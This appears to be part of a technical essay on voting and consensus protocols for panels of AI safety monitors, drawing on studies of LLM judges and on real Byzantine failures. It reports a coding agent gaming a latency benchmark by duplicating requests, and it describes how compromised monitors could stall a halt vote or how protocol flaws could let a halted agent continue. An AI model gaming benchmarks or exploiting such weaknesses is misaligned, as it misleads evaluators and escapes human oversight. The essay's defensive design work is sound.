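*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their minds because of better arguments or because others outnumber them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a question about science or technology, and a panel of three or seven models decided which was right. The researchers gave some judges a true background belief in their instructions and the others a false one, so that one group outnumbered the other by one judge. Half the panels had a misinformed majority, which kept accuracy near 50 percent by design.

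| How three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 decided | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by each judge's confidence | 55.3% |
| Simple majority vote | 53.8% |
| Three rounds of discussion, then individual answers | 50.0% |
| Three rounds of discussion with a forced consensus | 44.0% |

Judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 percent of minority judges gave in. In panels of three, minority judges with the correct answer abandoned it in 26 percent of cases, while those with a wrong answer corrected it in 18 percent.

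In panels of seven that mixed five models from three companies, only 11 percent of minority judges who were right gave in to the majority, and 28 percent of those who were wrong corrected themselves. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58 to 64 percent but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels with seven copies of one model. Adding judges without adding variety did not help. Similarly, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent voters.

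Carro and colleagues also tested people. Taking a majority vote among them after they read the debate raised accuracy from 43 to 63 percent. Some also discussed the question in small groups after reading, but this did not improve accuracy.

In a group of safety monitors, the minority may be the ones that noticed the danger. Suppose three of the seven would vote to halt, which meets the threshold. If the monitors discuss first and one of the three switches to the majority, the agent continues. The monitors should therefore broadcast their votes before they read each other's arguments. If they discuss afterwards, the operator can decide in advance whether the discussion may cancel a halt or only add one.

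Newer models do not always give in to the other models in a group. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models, including several GPT-5.6 models, discuss 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. In 92 to 97 percent of comparisons, a member chose the same option at the end as at the start. The members' expressions of agreement varied much more with their instructions. When they were told to be friendly, 71 to 96 percent of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10 to 19 percent when they were told to be hostile. A program that tries to detect consensus from the tone of a conversation could therefore report agreement when no member has changed its position, so it should compare the verdicts themselves.

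### Deciding when to stop

Models that discuss freely need a rule for when to stop. Hu and colleagues count how many judges are right on each question in a set after each round, and stop when the distribution of these counts has barely changed for two rounds in a row. The rule requires the correct answers, so an operator can use it on test cases to choose a round limit but can't use it to end a live discussion.

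Stopping rules for live use depend only on agreement. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), another model scores how closely the agents' positions match after each round, and a statistical test determines whether to stop. The paper presents this as a way to save computation and does not claim that it improves the answers. Ruan and colleagues stop when enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of consecutive rounds, such as two of three agents for two rounds.

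Requiring a stable majority protects against a chance agreement, but compromised monitors can exploit it. Suppose three of the five correct monitors firmly favour halting and two firmly favour continuing. The two compromised monitors, F and G, can vote "halt" in odd rounds and "continue" in even ones. The majority then changes every round and the discussion never ends, whereas signature chains always end after three rounds. Ruan and colleagues' design offers no defence against this attack because it assumes that agents fail only by falling silent.

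Each round of discussion also takes much longer than a round of messages between programs, because every model has to read and write again. Ruan and colleagues measured how long the fastest and slowest of their three models took per round.

| Test | Fastest model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.3 s | 15.2 s |
| General knowledge | 2.5 s | 45.0 s |
| Competition mathematics | 5.8 s | 370.6 s |

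No single model was always the slowest, so leaving one out would not solve the problem. The system moves on as soon as enough answers agree and cancels the rest. It was 1.2 to 20 times faster than the alternatives, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percent of theirs.

Running the agreement protocol in software can save even more time. If seven monitors each take 45 seconds to assess an action and consult their models again in three further rounds, they need three minutes. If the models give only the first verdict and software handles the three further rounds at half a second each, the group finishes in 46.5 seconds.

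### Stronger models

None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026 in a group that must reach a joint verdict. Zanolini had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 check payments, but each voted on its own. Since Qwen3-14B succeeded four times as often as Qwen3-8B in the number game, today's best models would probably do much better than either, so the 41.6 percent figure is little evidence of how they would perform.

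The closest test, by Lee and colleagues, used problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Four honest agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and three saboteurs gave bad answers. Before any discussion, the four honest agents solved every problem, so a majority vote among all seven would have been right every time. Discussion could therefore only lower their accuracy. After six rounds in which agents scored and filtered each other's answers, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 93 percent. With the method that relies on reported confidence, it fell to 10 percent.

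## What running systems show

The proofs allow for a compromised monitor that sends different messages to different monitors, and engineers have seen machines do this by accident. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes a series of such incidents in the digital control system of a major airliner type. According to a synopsis by RVS, a German research group that studies computer failures, the incidents almost led to the whole type being grounded. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* defines a Byzantine fault as one that shows different symptoms to different observers. This definition includes equivocation but doesn't require intent, and none of the failures described below involved an attacker.

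### Four healthy computers that all disagreed

On 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was being fueled for mission STS-124, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the remaining two, and NASA had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two also began to disagree with each other, so no two computers agreed.

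All four computers were working properly. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the split to a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data over a shared cable. The crack turned the diode into a capacitor, which made some bits in each message too short. Whether a computer could still read those bits depended on how sensitive its receiver was. The least sensitive receiver missed them first, and the others began to miss them as the crack widened. The unit repeated its bad messages 25 times a second, according to Driscoll, so it sent about 75 between the first split and the second.

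Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but NASA blames the shuttle's fault-handling software, whose designers had not planned for such faults. Driscoll thinks that switching to the shuttle's backup computer by hand would probably not have helped in 2008. The same weakness had appeared earlier in a laboratory, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable, the signals bounced back, and the computers split two against two. The shuttle is deVadoss and Artzt's main precedent for voting among AI models.

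He also warns against systems that vote out dissenting members, because one bad sender can make healthy members expel each other. Researchers saw this happen in TTP/C, a data network developed for electronically controlled cars. They bombarded one of its controller chips with heavy ions, and the damaged chip sometimes sent its messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted those messages while chips with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that stopped communicating. The chips in the smaller group were supposed to shut down. When the faulty chip was in the larger group, it could keep running and split the remaining chips again. The whole system failed in several of many thousands of test runs. Later versions of the chip have better protection.

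A group of AI monitors that expels any member that disagrees with the majority could shrink in the same way. It is safer to require several accusations before expelling a member, as Abraham and Dolev's protocol does.

### An airliner that lost three computers at once

On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 with 87 people on board lost all three of its primary flight control computers as it touched down in Taipei. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers stopped working. The pilots braked manually and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway, with nobody hurt.

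Each computer has two channels that calculate the rudder command separately, and it shuts down if their results differ too much. The investigators, whose findings Aviation Safety Network reproduces, blamed poor synchronisation between the channels. While a pilot was moving the pedals, the first computer's channels produced rudder commands that were too far apart, and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, whose channels were also poorly synchronised.

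Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, identifies this as the Byzantine generals problem and describes how Lamport's solution would have avoided it. If the two channels had first agreed on a single pedal reading, they would have calculated the same command. But the case doesn't fit the Byzantine model exactly, because no part was broken and the pedal moved between the two channels' readings. It also resembles failures of monitors built on the same model, since three computers with the same weakness gave little more protection than one.

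Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, reports that the same components on an A330 had already suffered a Byzantine failure in service, though the people who wrote it up did not recognise it as one. He expected the recommended fixes to make a repeat far less likely but not to remove the cause. Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, suspects a variant of the problem in another incident, in which a thrust reverser stayed deployed on one engine while the pilots aborted a landing.

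Nobody knows how common such faults are. Driscoll estimates that a typical designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on work with real systems, while a safety-critical system may be allowed only one failure in ten million to a billion hours. A designer who has never seen a certain fault therefore has little evidence that it is rare enough to meet that limit. Most faults disappear before anyone can examine them, and companies don't like to publish the rest. The known cases prove that Byzantine faults happen, but an operator can't use them to decide how large t should be.

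A system may also lack the network capacity to add full protection late in its design. The Boeing 777's cockpit information system has full protection against Byzantine faults, according to Driscoll, who worked on it. The aircraft's flight controls have a weaker mechanism, similar to signed messages, because their designers discovered the problem when the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for a full exchange. Seven AI monitors that send each other 126 short messages per verdict are unlikely to face that limit.

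### Six minutes without agreement, six hours of disruption

On 2 November 2020, a network switch at the internet company Cloudflare partly failed for six minutes. It still carried some traffic, so the machines connected to it did not move everything to the working switch paired with it. Lianza and Snook describe in *A Byzantine failure in the real world* how this affected three servers that kept a shared record for managing Cloudflare's databases. The servers used Raft, a leader-based protocol designed to tolerate crashes.

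Server 1 could reach server 2 but not server 3, the leader. Server 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while server 2, which could still reach the leader, kept voting for server 3. The record couldn't be updated during the elections, so two groups of databases couldn't report that their main database was healthy. An automatic system then promoted a copy in each group to main database.

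The switch recovered by itself, but a software defect made it necessary to rebuild all the other copies. This took hours for the database that handles logins, and the new main database couldn't handle the load alone. The disruption lasted six hours and 33 minutes. At times a quarter of the requests to Cloudflare's programming interface failed, and its customer dashboard ran up to 80 times slower. The network that delivers customers' websites kept working.

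In a postscript, Lianza and Snook accept their readers' objection that this was an omission fault, since messages went missing but no server sent false ones. Three servers are enough to tolerate one such fault, even when delays are uncertain. Servers 2 and 3 formed a majority and could reach each other throughout, so a protocol that prevented server 1 from disrupting them could have continued. Lianza and Snook still defend protocols like Raft, arguing that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to build and debug.

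Most of the damage came from the automatic response to the missing agreement. Cloudflare later changed its settings so the system would not promote a copy so quickly. An operator who programs an automatic action for cases where monitors don't reach a verdict in time should check how long that action takes to undo.

### Measured times, from milliseconds to minutes

When nothing fails, agreement takes little longer than it takes a few messages to travel. In Google's database Spanner, a leader stores each change with a majority of the database's copies. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) reported in *Spanner* that a simple change to Google's advertising database, which had five copies spread across both coasts of the United States, took 72 milliseconds on average. That time includes two message delays, one for the leader's message and one for the replies, plus other work such as waiting for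 earlier changes to finish, so each delay was at most 36 milliseconds on average.

Longer distances add to the delay. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) tested several protocols on a computer cluster that imitated the delays between distant sites. One of them, SwiftPaxos, took 115 milliseconds per write with five or nine copies and an equal mix of reads and writes.

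Blockchains can be much slower. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, participants who put down a deposit and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. Each validator votes once every 6.4 minutes, which spreads out the traffic. A block normally becomes final after two successive voting rounds, each supported by validators holding two thirds of the deposits.

| System | Steps to agreement | Typical time | Time per step |
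|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner, both US coasts | 2 message delays | 72 ms | up to 36 ms |
| SwiftPaxos, imitated long distances | at least 2 message delays | 115 ms | up to 58 ms |
| Ethereum | 2 voting rounds | about 13 minutes | 6.4 minutes |

In May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalising blocks twice, for about 25 minutes on the 11th and about an hour on the 12th. Two widely used validator programs had overloaded their machines while processing outdated votes, and more than a third of the validators did not submit their own votes on time. Validators with other software kept adding blocks, so transactions continued, but no blocks became final for about nine voting rounds on the second day. Having many validators run programs with the same weakness was enough to cause this, without any of them lying.

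If seven monitors ran on different continents and each message took 60 milliseconds to arrive, PBFT's four message delays would add up to about a quarter of a second. Most language models take far longer than that to assess an action.

A failed leader causes a longer delay than the messages do. When Burgelin and colleagues shut down the leader in a group of five, the protocol they were testing took up to about three seconds to return to 90 percent of its normal output.

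### A faster protocol designed by AI

A coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol designed that protocol, A-GREEMENT. Burgelin and colleagues gave the agent notes on 22 papers about consensus protocols, a framework for building and timing new ones, and a library of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agent went through 20 rounds of design and testing, then proved that the final protocol always gives consistent answers. This took about 24 hours and cost around $199. The formal description and proof accounted for more than 90 percent of the text the model processed.

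A-GREEMENT keeps copies of a database and allows some of them to answer readers without consulting the others. To ensure that these copies never miss a completed change, a write counts as complete only after a majority and every copy allowed to answer for that entry have accepted it. The protocol then handles writes differently depending on how often clients use the entry:

- For some of the busiest entries, one copy near the readers keeps answering with the old value until all the other necessary copies have accepted the new one.
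- For ordinary entries, the copies send their acceptances straight to the client that requested the change.
- For rarely used entries, the client skips the leader and writes directly to a fixed majority of the copies. If no other write interferes, this takes one round trip.

The researchers compared it with existing protocols, including SwiftPaxos and Bodega, in the six test networks with five or nine copies. When half the requests were writes, the average times were:

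| | A-GREEMENT | SwiftPaxos | Bodega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 56.5 ms | 115.0 ms | 77.2 ms |
| Write | 145.4 ms | 115.2 ms | 212.6 ms |

A-GREEMENT's overall average latency was 12.2 percent lower than that of SwiftPaxos, the fastest alternative, because faster reads outweighed slower writes. However, its 99th-percentile latency rose by 13.8 percent. When only 5 percent of requests were writes, its average latency was 33.3 percent lower than that of Bodega, the best alternative in that test.

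These gains would be useful for a shared record of which AI agents have permission to act. A gateway might read the record before every action, while monitors would rarely change it. But A-GREEMENT tolerates only crashes, so a gateway that reads a compromised copy could let a halted agent continue.

While building the proof library, the AI also found four flaws in existing protocols that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported. Two are in EPaxos Revisited and can make copies carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two are in Bodega and would be dangerous in a record of permissions:

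- With an optional shortcut switched on, one gateway can read that an agent has been halted, after which a second gateway asks the leader and finds no halt.
- Monitor A writes "continue", but the confirmation is slow to arrive. B reads the new entry and changes it to "halt". A's software then repeats its request under a new number, and "continue" overwrites B's halt.

In the second case, the copies agree on the order of the requests, but the software treats one request as two. A proof that covers only agreement would not rule out this error.

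The agent also exploited a weakness in the benchmark, which gave every message its own random delay. It sent each request twice over separate connections and used whichever copy arrived first, which would rarely help on a real network. The researchers removed this trick, along with a flaw the agent had copied from Bodega. They also note that the Lean proof applies to a model of the protocol, so a person still has to check that the program matches it. The proof doesn't establish that requests always finish.

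The tools account for part of the improvement. Without them, the same model improved on SwiftPaxos by only about 8 percent in 20 rounds, although the researchers did not design this as a controlled comparison.

### How AI auditors and governments share findings

Institutions that examine AI systems coordinate much more loosely than these computers do. The American and British AI safety institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They ran separate but complementary tests and published the results in a joint report. The report gave no shared verdict on whether Anthropic should release the model, so the institutes didn't need a procedure for reaching one. A wider network of national institutes has also run joint exercises, mainly to compare and improve testing methods.

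Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

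State laws set deadlines for developers to report to the government. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California already requires reports within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). These deadlines don't require independent auditors to compare their findings or act together.

No public arrangement appears to specify how several AI auditors or governments would agree on one verdict, such as an order to halt a system. Such an arrangement would have to name the members, state how many may fail or act in bad faith, and set a deadline for each exchange. It would also need a rule for turning their findings into a verdict and a default in case they don't reach one.

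The number of rounds would not be a serious obstacle. If seven institutes exchanged signed findings once a day and up to two might be compromised, signature chains would give every uncompromised institute the same list of findings after three days, which is as long as New York will give a developer to report an incident. Three days would be far too slow for an AI agent that is already causing harm, so the institutes would need to let software exchange their signed verdicts within seconds.
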